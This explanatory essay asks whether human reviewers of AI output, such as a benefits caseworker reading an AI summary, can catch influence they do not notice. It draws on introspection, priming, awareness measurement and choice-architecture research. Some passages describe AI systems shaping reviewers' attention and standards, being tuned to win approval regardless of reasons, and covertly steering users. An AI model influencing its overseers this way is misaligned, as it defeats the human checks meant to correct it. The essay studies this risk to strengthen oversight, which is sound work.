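# Whether human oversight can catch AI influence that people do not notice

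## Influence people do not notice, and what human oversight assumes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person inspects what an AI system produces and can approve it, correct it, rate it or stop it. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office opens a disability claim that an AI system has recommended refusing. She reads the system's one-page summary, leafs through the forty-page file, finds nothing important missing from the summary, and confirms the refusal.

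When a reviewer signs off on a file after reading an AI system's summary, her signature is a check on the system only if she would have noticed a bad summary. But she relied on that summary to learn what mattered in the file. Rankings, default options, the order of items and the wording of a text can all move people's choices without their realising it, and AI systems now produce or arrange all of these. The people meant to catch a system that does this badly read the same kind of material, so it can influence them too.

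### Three grades of unawareness

The phrase "influence below conscious attention" conflates three situations that call for different evidence. An *unperceived cue* is a stimulus that the person does not consciously see or hear. For example, an office worker grows irritable because of a ventilation hum too faint and steady for her to hear. With *unnoticed influence*, the person perceives the cue but does not realise that it changed her judgement. A diner might read the whole menu and order the fish because it is listed first, but say if asked that she felt like fish. With *underestimated influence*, the person knows that the cue affects his judgement but underestimates how much. A shopper might know that the shop prints "was £120" on the tag to make £80 look cheap, and think he has allowed for it, but still pay more than he would have without the tag.

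Researchers have long studied unperceived cues in the laboratory and disagreed about them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people followed a voice in one ear while sequences of tones played in the other. Afterwards the listeners reported hearing no tones and could not tell the old sequences from new ones, yet they liked the old ones better.

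Most of the evidence about AI instead concerns output that people can see but whose influence they miss or underestimate, such as a chatbot's reply, a ranked list or a summary. The caseworker saw every word, but she may not know how the words affected her judgement, or how much.

### Why asking people is a poor test

Nisbett and Wilson, two psychologists then at the University of Michigan, gave the classic argument against trusting people's own accounts of what influenced them. In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When the interviewers then asked directly whether position might have played a part,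 virtually everyone denied it, and many looked worried at the question.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would be a plausible cause, rather than by recalling what went on in their heads. For example, the knit of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table.

If that is right, people should report accurately when the real cause is also the plausible one, and a stranger should be able to guess the cause just as accurately. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details in the file, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other women,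 who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a person. The readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of the applicant's intelligence, and the strangers' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers' correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her. It was 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility, and the strangers did about equally badly on these.

People can also report influence that did not occur. In another study, a power saw ran in the hallway while students watched a documentary. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one rating. So a reviewer's admission that a summary "probably swayed me a bit" is not much better evidence than a denial.

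Memory is also of limited help in noticing influence. Nisbett and Wilson recount a study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman of high-school students' views on busing, the transport of pupils between districts to integrate schools. A student working for the experimenters argued against the opinion of everyone else in a small group, and converted most of those who had favoured busing. When asked to recall their original view, and warned that the experimenters would check, the converts remembered having been, on average, against it. None reported that the discussion had changed their position. Similarly, a reviewer checking whether her standards have slipped may misremember what they used to be.

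Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which cues would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not establish that people could never report such influences accurately.

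The main later criticism is about the question the interviewers asked. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) take up a point Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978, that the shoppers were almost certainly not basing their decisions on position. People tend to go along a row from left to right, comparing each item with the one before. Suppose a shopper prefers the current pair as long as it is no worse than the previous one. If the stockings are identical, this rule leads her to the right-most pair every time. She is then telling the truth when she says she chose on quality and denies that position mattered. A fair test would have asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, but nobody did. A recent philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), makes the related objection that researchers have confused the causes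 of a decision process with the process itself, and that a person could introspect only the process.

This seems a strong objection to a theory of introspection, but it matters less for oversight. Even if every shopper described her rule honestly and correctly, rearranging the pairs would have changed which one she took, and she did not know it. Someone who controls the order in which she considers things can steer her without tampering with her reasoning. An AI system that ranks a list or summarises a file controls that order.

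The broader claim, that people understand their own decisions no better than an onlooker does, has held up less well. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In the basic task, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed on nine attributes, then stated how much weight each attribute had carried. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants also reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy.

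That is good evidence that people can say which reasons they weighed. But every attribute in the task, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby, was an acknowledged reason for choosing. The caseworker could probably describe her criteria just as accurately, but she cannot say what made the file look complete.

Newell and Shanks look beyond the stocking study and find little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in any of the areas they review. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) replied that this argument holds against the idea of an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warned readers not to infer that no unconscious influences on decisions exist. An influence goes unnoticed when a cue affects a person's choice and the person cannot report the effect, which requires no hidden intelligence in the mind. The researchers found the stocking effect by counting the choices of many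 shoppers, and no single shopper's answer could have revealed it.

### Five steps of review and the independence assumption

Human review of an AI system can be laid out in five steps, here with the caseworker's claim as the example.

1. **Output.** The system recommends refusal and generates a summary.
2. **Presentation.** The office's software displays the summary first, with the file behind a tab and a highlighted button marked "confirm".
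3. **Attention.** The caseworker reads some pages closely, skims others and skips the rest.
4. **Judgement.** She compares what she has seen with her idea of a well-handled claim.
5. **Action.** She confirms, corrects or escalates.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, describes the reviewer's part as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The five-step version adds the system's contribution before that loop and separates what a reviewer looks at from how she judges it.

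The *independence assumption* is the premise that the system under review has not already shaped the reviewer's attention and standards. The way the system presents its output can make this assumption false. A bad output alone does not, since review exists to catch bad outputs. The system has shaped the caseworker's attention if she reads its summary and then opens only the pages it cites. It has shaped her judgement if she assesses the summary's completeness by a standard she learned from that summary, or from the two hundred earlier ones the same system produced. Faults in her action mostly follow from these faults in attention and judgement, although a highlighted button can also influence her action directly.

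Failures of attention and failures of judgement show up differently in a reviewer's decisions. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones and how much evidence she wants before she objects. Let *H* be the share of faulty outputs she flags and *F* the share of sound outputs she flags by mistake, and let *z* convert a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Her sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and her criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

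Suppose the caseworker at first flags 80 per cent of faulty summaries and 20 per cent of sound ones, and a year later flags 60 and 8 per cent. Her sensitivity, or ability to tell faulty summaries from sound ones, has barely changed (1.68 before, 1.66 after). But her criterion, or how much evidence she wants before she objects, has risen from 0 to 0.58, and she now misses a quarter of the faults she used to catch. If she had stopped opening the relevant pages, her sensitivity would have fallen instead. The higher criterion might even have been sensible if the system had improved in the meantime, so it is hard for her to recognise the change as a lapse.

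### What the published conditions cover

Researchers have tried to state what a person needs in order to oversee an AI system effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions, which later work has taken up:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, so a stop button has to be connected to something.
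- **Epistemic access:** the person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which includes what the system is doing, what the risks are and which intervention would help.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide for any available course of action and follow through, as someone exhausted, drunk or bored into inattention may not.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

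The caseworker can override the recommendation, is rested, and cares about claimants. Epistemic access is therefore the only condition that could exclude a reviewer whom the system has already influenced.

In discussing independent thinking, Sterz and colleagues describe a judge who sees a high computer-generated score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The score acts as an anchor that pulls the judge's later judgement towards it, and the judge selectively notices information that fits it. They say that this undermines epistemic access, and they mention two remedies, which are making people think about a case for some time before they decide and withholding the system's output until they have made up their minds. Although they recognise this influence, they list independent thinking as one of sixteen example factors that help or hinder oversight, rather than as a condition in its own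 right. The other factors include time pressure, job design and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it).

One could stretch epistemic access to cover this case, since knowing one's decision situation might include knowing how the summary has changed one's reading of the file. Sterz and colleagues also allow that a reviewer sometimes needs knowledge of norms, so a shifted standard could count as a gap in that knowledge. But epistemic access in this broader sense is hard to check. An office can test an override button, look at a duty roster and ask about conflicts of interest. If it asks the caseworker whether she knows enough about her situation, however, she will sincerely say yes, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give reason to discount her answer.

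Gaube and colleagues break the requirements down more finely. The relevant information must be available, the reviewer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible. They list prior beliefs, experience and biases of judgement among the things that affect interpretation, so their scheme includes the influenced reviewer, though mostly as someone who was already biased before the review. Their criterion of success is more useful. They define effectiveness by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, a measure that would register the influence on a reviewer whether or not she was aware of it, provided that somebody else did the measuring.

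Reviewers in ordinary oversight tasks often see the system's answer from the start. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer if they checked them all. Participants had a sample solution and the students' answers, with the system's points already on them. The workshops show how easily a review task that looks sensible can leave reviewers no chance to form their own judgement before seeing the system's. They were about designing better interfaces, so they cannot show how far the points influenced anyone's marking.

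### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and nudging

Some influence on a reviewer is unobjectionable. If the summary quotes the medical report and gives the page, and the caseworker changes her mind because of what the report says, that is *persuasion*, which is influence by reasons she can inspect. *Manipulation* bypasses or degrades her reasoning, for instance through wording that plays on her fear of missing a daily quota. *Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief, so an honest error in the summary does not qualify. *Nudging* works through the way someone presents the options, called choice architecture, as when a designer preselects "confirm".

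Usage varies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change beliefs or behaviour. It treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation, and it calls influence by reasons "rational persuasion". It also distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A manipulated person suffers the first even if the resulting decision does her no damage. The same distinction applies to human review. If a summary manipulates a caseworker into confirming a correct refusal, she has done the claimant no wrong, but she has not checked the decision.

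Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold in *Online Manipulation* that it does. They define it as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power", and contrast it with persuasion, which appeals to that power openly, and coercion, which removes acceptable options. On this account, only some nudges are manipulative, and manipulation does not have to create a false belief.

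People can read a message without noticing how it influences them. In one of their cases, the ride-hailing company Uber's app showed drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an arbitrary sum of earnings, such as $330. The drivers could read the notice, but it exploited a known weakness, people's preoccupation with reaching goals, and a driver could keep driving without realizing that this was why.

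Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. His counterexample is the guilt trip, which is manipulation even when the target sees exactly what is going on and gives in anyway. Hidden influence is not always manipulation either, since a nurse who assists at an operation affects the patient unnoticed without manipulating them.

Klenk acknowledges that the hidden view matches ordinary usage and solves a real problem. If the target sees the influence and willingly goes along, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Secrecy distinguishes manipulation from both cases. Klenk distinguishes it by carelessness instead. On this account, a manipulator wants a certain result and does not care whether the method used to get it shows the other person any reasons for it.

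The guilt trip seems a sound counterexample, and the disagreement matters in practice. A reviewer may know that a system's confident tone affects her but underestimate how much. On a strict reading of Susser and colleagues, her awareness counts against calling this influence manipulation, while Klenk's account leaves the question open. His account also fits a system that its developers have tuned to win approval regardless of whether it does so by giving good reasons, even if nobody tried to conceal anything.

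Neither definition is enough to determine whether a review is independent. A designer who puts the summary above the file to save time is not manipulating anyone, but the caseworker still has the summary in mind when she reads the file.

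## Priming and the problem of measuring awareness

Priming occurs when exposure to one thing changes how someone later responds to another. For example, a caseworker who has just read the word "inconsistent" in a summary might interpret an ambiguous doctor's note less charitably. Priming experiments in the 1990s and 2000s supplied the most striking evidence that trivial cues can steer people without their knowledge. Much of that evidence has since been discredited, and researchers studying AI could easily repeat the mistakes behind it.

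### What an unseen cue can do

Psychologists mostly study unperceived cues with masked priming. In a simple version, a person has to press the left key when a 1 appears on the screen and the right key when a 2 appears. Each trial has four steps:

1. The prime, say a 1, flashes up for about 30 milliseconds.
2. A mask, such as a patch of jumbled lines, replaces it at once, so that the person does not see the digit.
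3. The target, a 1 or a 2, appears in plain view.
4. The person presses a key, and the computer records how long she took.

People commonly respond faster when the prime and the target call for the same key and the gap between them is short, according to *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues*. A masked word can also speed up recognition of a word with a related meaning, as "bread" does for "butter". *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* treats the speed-up as a prototype of automatic processing because people cannot plan around a word they have not seen.

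The basic priming effect is well established. *Electrophysiological activation by masked primes* cites many successful replications, although it treats as open whether an unseen cue can have effects that depend on its meaning. But the effect is a change of hundredths of a second in the timing of a key press that comes moments after the cue and is closely related to it. Researchers have long disputed whether primes can also change complex behaviour, such as what people buy or how they treat each other.

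### Subliminal advertising

The most famous claim of that kind was fabricated. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen too briefly for the audience to notice, and had raised sales by 57.7 and 18.1 per cent. Other researchers tried to reproduce this and failed. Five years later Vicary admitted that the experiment was "a gimmick". Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that his confession got far less attention than the original claim.

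*Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006) tested in a controlled experiment whether subliminally flashing a brand name affects what people choose. While participants did a visual detection task, the researchers flashed "Lipton Ice" 25 times, or a meaningless string of the same letters for the control group. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The prime made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty.

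Even this modest result has been hard to replicate. Another team ran a similar experiment on 230 people, varying how thirsty they were, and saw hints of an effect. When they repeated only the condition that should have worked best, with 146 people made as thirsty as possible, they found no effect. If the effect is real, it seems easy to block. The British Psychological Society describes a 2013 follow-up, co-authored by Karremans, in which a warning protected people from the brand prime.

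### Words about old age and a slow walk

In one experiment in *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996), Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave 34 New York University students 30 jumbled sets of five words and asked them to make a four-word sentence from each. Half of the sets contained a word about rudeness for one group and a word about politeness for another, while a control group saw neutral words. Each student then had to fetch the experimenter, who was busy in a staged conversation. Students who had seen the rude words waited 326 seconds on average before interrupting, compared with 519 for the neutral words and 558 for the polite ones. These averages are rough, because 21 of the 34 students never interrupted and the researchers stopped timing at ten minutes.

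In the best-known experiment, the words were about old age, and a confederate timed how long students took to walk down the corridor afterwards. Students who saw those words walked more slowly. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and got standardised effect sizes (*d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation) of 1.04 and 0.79. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

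The students could read every word, so the claim was about unnoticed influence rather than unperceived cues, though a third experiment used faces flashed too fast to see. Bargh and colleagues remarked that priming had affected behaviour much more than it usually affects people's impressions of others, even though behaviour is further removed from the words. In hindsight this looks like a reason to doubt the result, although they took it as a discovery.

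### When the experimenters expected a result

In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and sealed the word task in envelopes so the experimenters would not know which version each student received. The primed students took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor and the others took 6.39, a difference easily explained by chance.

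They then did a second experiment, in which the experimenters were the real subjects. They recruited ten people to run the sessions and spent an hour persuading half of them that primed participants would walk more slowly and the other half that they would walk faster. The first "participant" each experimenter met was an actor who behaved as predicted. This time the experimenters knew who had been primed. They also timed each walk by hand, because the researchers had told them that the sensors were unreliable. Fifty students took part, with these average times in seconds:

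| What experimenters expected of primed students | Sensors, primed | Sensors, unprimed | Stopwatch, primed | Stopwatch, unprimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | 6.95 | 6.52 | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | 6.07 | 6.01 | 5.80 | 6.43 |

According to the sensors, primed students walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. Doyen and colleagues suggest that the experimenters gave off some cue, perhaps by moving or talking more slowly, even though they were following a script. In the other group, the sensors recorded no effect of the words, but the experimenters' stopwatch times showed primed students walking over half a second faster.

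The experimenters' expectations therefore distorted the result by changing both what the students did and what the experimenters wrote down. Both can happen to anyone who evaluates an AI system. A tester who has heard that a new version of a chatbot is safer may ask it gentler questions, and so get better answers, and she may also mark a borderline answer as acceptable. Her task is probably more vulnerable to bias than theirs, because deciding whether a summary is fair leaves more room for interpretation than timing a walk. The researchers discovered the stopwatch error only because they had a second measurement that the experimenters did not control.

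This experiment was also small, with about a dozen students in each cell of the table and only five experimenters holding each belief. It is good evidence that expectations can produce such a result, but it does not show how often they do.

It also does not prove that expectations produced the original result. Bargh replied that his experimenter had not known which students were primed, and the 1996 article reports that precaution for the experiment on interrupting. He also argued that Doyen's team had drawn attention to walking, had used so many old-age words that students might notice the theme, and had tested Belgians, who might not associate age with slowness. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical history on a blog about replicability in psychology, answers some of these points. For example, Doyen's team had chosen their words by asking 80 people what they associated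 with old age, whereas Bargh's team had never checked what their students associated with it. Doyen's team also ran a further replication to meet Bargh's objections, which also failed.

In 1998, before Doyen's failure, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues had compared old-age words with neutral ones and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. They published the work as a success because another condition had produced a different, significant effect. Replication Index pools 15 tests of old-age priming available by 2012 and, after correcting for unpublished failures, estimates an average *d* of 0.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true effect, an experiment on 30 people would reach significance about one time in five, and two in a row would both do so about 4 per cent of the time. So either Bargh and colleagues were lucky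 or something in their procedure inflated the effect.

### Why published averages and replications disagree

Averages over the whole literature look much more favourable to priming. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, combined 352 effects of words related to an action or goal and found an average *d* of about 0.35. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, extended the analysis to 862 effects from 351 studies, with primes such as money, God and national flags. They found an average of 0.37 and concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon".

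In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) examined 70 close replications of 49 original findings. A close replication follows the earlier experiment's procedure as exactly as possible. Twelve of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and all 12 were among the 18 whose teams included an original author. The original studies had an average effect of 0.72, while the 52 independent replications had an average effect of 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

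Small sample sizes explain much of the disagreement. With 15 people in each group, as in the walking experiments, a difference reaches statistical significance only if the observed *d* is about 0.75 or more. If the true effect is 0.1 and a hundred laboratories run the experiment, four or five will get a significant positive result by luck. If journals publish only those results, the average published effect will be at least 0.75. Flexible analysis makes this worse, because a researcher who can drop participants or choose among several outcomes has more chances to reach significance.

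To correct for missing studies, meta-analysts have to assume something about which ones are missing. Dai and colleagues tried several assumptions. If researchers had mostly left results unpublished when they were not significant in either direction, the corrected average was 0.27. If they had published only significant positive results, it was 0.03. Dai and colleagues prefer the first assumption because their data include some negative effects, and another method still gave 0.14 under extreme bias. But most priming researchers predicted a direction, so they may well have left results unpublished when they went the opposite way. The 13 effects from preregistered studies, for which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, averaged only 0.02.

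Dai and colleagues give reasons for caution about that last figure. It rests on only thirteen effects, most of them from replications. People who replicate studies also have choices to make, and may find a failure easier to publish. Other defenders of priming argue that it depends on subtle features of the setting, which a new laboratory may unknowingly change. The independent teams also tested only 35 different findings, which they may have picked because they doubted them.

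The independent replications count against the argument from subtle settings. If priming worked only in some settings, the results should have varied more than chance would produce, with some teams finding sizeable effects. Mac Giolla and colleagues found practically no variation beyond sampling error. It also seems unlikely that more than 160 researchers all lacked a skill that the original authors had. The original authors' better record could reflect flexible analysis or expectations like those of Doyen's experimenters.

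Recent replications have not restored confidence in priming research. In 2025, 24 student groups in six countries tested 3,774 people and found no evidence that priming a desire for status makes people favour environmentally friendly products. Replications of a 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer are more relevant to human review because the outcome was a judgement. In the original, people who had unscrambled hostile sentences later judged an ambiguous character as more hostile. *Registered Replication Report* (2018) concluded that the method does not produce an effect that researchers could routinely detect, although one measure differed slightly in the predicted direction.

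The replications seem the better guide to whether a particular published effect is real. Some primes may still affect some behaviour, since a literature this varied could contain a few true effects among many false ones. Given the variation that Dai and colleagues report, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 1.15, so the average of 0.37 is not much use for predicting how a particular cue will affect a particular reviewer.

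Even if that average were right, it would not show that people were unaware. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) points out that 84 per cent of the effects came from visible primes, and only 38 per cent came from studies that systematically asked participants what they had noticed. Few sceptics doubt that a cue can influence people who notice it.

### How researchers test awareness

Researchers usually test for awareness by asking increasingly specific questions at the end of the experiment, which psychologists call funnel debriefing. An interviewer might start by asking what the study was about and end by asking whether the participant saw any link between the word task and her walking. Bargh and colleagues questioned 19 students this way, and only one appeared to be aware of the influence. But Doyen and colleagues note that it is unclear what the others were unaware of. A student might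 have missed the theme of the words, the change in her walking, or the connection between the two.

Doyen and colleagues asked separately about the cue and its effect on behaviour. In their first experiment, only four of the primed students said that the sentences had to do with old people. But when the researchers made everyone choose among pictures of four kinds of person, primed students picked the elderly one more often than chance, so they knew something about the cue that they had not volunteered. About 96 per cent still saw no link between the sentences and their walking.

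For masked primes, researchers need to check that people really saw nothing. A short duration does not guarantee this. *The Right Inferior Frontal Gyrus Plays an Important Role* excluded studies with primes longer than 50 milliseconds because people may see them, whereas *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming* admitted primes of up to 100. A better check is to show a masked word on half of the trials and ask each time whether there was one. Suppose a participant says yes on 55 per cent of the trials with a word (hits) and on 45 per cent of those without (false alarms). Her sensitivity is the same *d′* that measured how well the caseworker told faulty summaries from sound ones:

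*d′* = *z*(0.55) − *z*(0.45) ≈ 0.126 − (−0.126) ≈ 0.25

Someone who sees nothing has a *d′* of zero, however often she says yes. This participant sees slightly more than nothing. The calculation must include false alarms, because a 55 per cent hit rate would not be evidence that she saw anything if she also said yes on 55 per cent of the blank trials.

### A weak test can miss awareness

A *d′* of 0.25 is hard to distinguish from zero. If the participant did 20 trials of each kind, a standard significance test would detect her sensitivity only about 10% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 400 trials of each kind. A researcher who uses the short test will usually find no significant evidence of awareness, and may then report that the participant was unaware.

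Miguel Vadillo and colleagues collected 67 experiments on contextual cuing, in which people search displays for a target and get faster at displays that recur. None had found significant awareness of the repetition, and the researchers who ran them had concluded that the learning was unconscious. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) reports that when Vadillo's team pooled the results, participants did show awareness, with an average *d* of 0.16 and a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.22. The average test had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting it. So dozens of studies may appear to agree that participants were unaware only because they share the same weak test.

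### Selecting the "unaware" afterwards creates an illusion

Another common approach is to test every participant's awareness, keep only those who score at or below chance, and see whether the cue still affected them. Shanks shows that this approach can find unconscious influence where there is none. He and Ben Newell had previously argued that convincing evidence of unconscious influence was scarce.

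He simulated 200 people. Each has a single level of knowledge, *S*, with an average and standard deviation of 1. It determines both how much the cue speeds her up in milliseconds, *X*, and her score on the awareness test, *Y*:

*X* = 100*S* + 30*e*ₓ

*Y* = 0.3*S* + *e*ᵧ

Here *e*ₓ and *e*ᵧ are random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. This model has no unconscious process. Someone with no knowledge gains nothing from the cue on average, and anyone who gains from it has some awareness too. But the awareness test is noisy, because its error is large compared with 0.3*S*.

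On average the cue sped people up by 101 milliseconds. Shanks then selected those who scored zero or less on the awareness test, and the cue had sped them up by 64 milliseconds. Most of them had some awareness but had been unlucky on the test. Their bad luck did not affect their response times, so their average speed-up was closer to everyone else's than their average awareness score was, an effect called regression to the mean. A researcher without access to the equations would mistake the 64 milliseconds for a substantial unconscious effect.

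The illusion grows stronger as the correlation *r* between the two measures weakens. If both are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, a person's predicted response to the cue is *r* times their awareness score. In the simulation *r* was 0.28, so people 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should be only about 0.36 below average in their response. If a researcher tested awareness by tossing a coin, *r* would be about zero, and the half labelled "unaware" would show the full effect.

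Shanks finds the same pattern in a well-known study of eye-blink conditioning by Robert Clark and Larry Squire. People learned to blink at a tone that came before a puff of air, then answered 17 questions about how the two were related. The researchers counted those with 12 or fewer correct answers as unaware. This "unaware" group showed conditioning when the tone and the puff overlapped, but not when there was a gap between them. Awareness and conditioning were almost uncorrelated in the first arrangement and correlated at about 0.7 in the second, so regression to the mean would produce this difference. Shanks acknowledges that regression does not explain why the correlations differed. His argument also does not rule out unconscious influence. In another of his simulations, some people really were unaware and selecting low scorers gave the correct answer, but a researcher could not have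 told from the results which of the two simulations had produced them.

Researchers still use the method, and *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* lists several recent examples. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* says the field has twice grown rapidly while its standards slipped and then collapsed after a critical review. It urges researchers to adopt methods that would convince a hardened sceptic.

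### A standard for studies of AI influence

Studies of AI could easily repeat these errors. Suppose a company gives some of its recruiters an AI system that favours one university, and afterwards asks them whether the system influenced them. If the company analyses only those who said no, and finds that they still favoured the university, it has not shown that the influence was unconscious. Some of them may have noticed the influence but forgotten it, misunderstood the question or not wanted to admit it.

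The company should instead assign recruiters at random to the biased system or a neutral one, compare the two groups' decisions, and ask both groups whether the system pushed them towards a university. If 30 per cent of those with the biased system say yes, but so do 25 per cent of those with the neutral one, *d′* is only about 0.15, which suggests little awareness. The low detection rates that researchers report for chatbots that covertly steer their users are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people say they were steered when they were not.

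The lessons from priming also suggest more general requirements. A study should have enough participants to detect a modest effect, which for a *d* of 0.3 means about 175 in each group. Researchers should preregister the analysis and report how precise their awareness test was, not only that it detected no awareness. Whoever scores the outcomes should not know which group a participant was in. Finally, a team with no stake in the result should be able to reproduce it, because behavioural priming failed this test.

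For human oversight, however, a study does not have to show that people were completely unaware. The participant with a *d′* of 0.25 sees the cue a little, which undermines a psychologist's claim that it was unconscious. But a reviewer who was only that sensitive to an AI system's influence would have hardly any protection from it. If the system had swayed her in half of her cases and she had to judge whether it had done so in each one, she would be right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

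## Defaults, framing and other choice architecture

Choice architecture, such as a default or the order of the options, is part of the decision itself, unlike the primes in the walking and brand-name experiments, which had little to do with the decision they were supposed to change. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their book *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. People can usually see the whole arrangement, but they may not notice its influence or may underestimate it.

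### Why people keep the default

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody chooses otherwise. Some countries register every adult as an organ donor unless they object, while others register only those who sign up. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of European countries by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, in which registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where donation was the default. That gap exaggerates the effect on people's decisions, because someone who has never thought about the matter counts as a donor in one country and a non-donor in another.

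Johnson and Goldstein therefore also ran an experiment, reported in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Among those told that residents were not donors by default, 42 per cent ended up as donors. The share was 82 per cent among those told that residents were donors by default, and 79 per cent among those who had to choose with no default. So the non-donor default lowered consent by 37 percentage points compared with a free choice, while the donor default raised it by only 3.

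Researchers have proposed several reasons why people keep defaults. The simplest is effort, since changing a pension plan means finding a form and filling it in. But Johnson and Goldstein's participants could switch with one click, so effort cannot explain much of their result. People may also take the default as implied advice from whoever set it. Or they may use it as a reference point. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, so someone who starts out as a donor may see opting out as giving something up. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists experimental support for all of these explanations and for others, including anchoring and social norms.

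The way to reduce a default's influence depends on why people accept it. If a caseworker's screen opens with "refuse" already selected, the office could make overriding it as easy as confirming it. Overriding would then take no extra effort, but she might still take the preselected answer for advice.

### Order and framing

The shoppers who preferred the right-most stockings were choosing among identical goods, but order can also matter when the options differ. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) studied elections in California, where a lottery determines the order of candidates on the ballot. Major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being listed first in primaries, but gained nothing detectable in general elections. A likely reason is that general-election ballots show each candidate's party, whereas candidates in a primary belong to the same one. Voters with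 less information may choose the first acceptable name, or treat its position as a sign of merit. Order could also affect a caseworker who reads a summary before reading the file.

Framing means describing the same facts in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent took the certain option. The other group could either accept 400 deaths for certain or take a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. Only 22 per cent of this group took the certain option, although its outcome was the same as the first group's.

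Tversky and Kahneman explained this by a shift in the reference point. "Saved" invites people to start from 600 deaths and count gains, and "die" invites them to start from no deaths and count losses. They also proposed that each additional life adds less to how good or bad an outcome feels. Their later work on money gambles put the felt size of an amount *x* at roughly *x*^0.88. Leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities, this gives:

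- **Gains:** 200^0.88 ≈ 106 for the certain option, against ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 for the gamble. The certain option feels better.
- **Losses:** 400^0.88 ≈ 195 for the certain option, against ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 for the gamble. The certain option feels worse.

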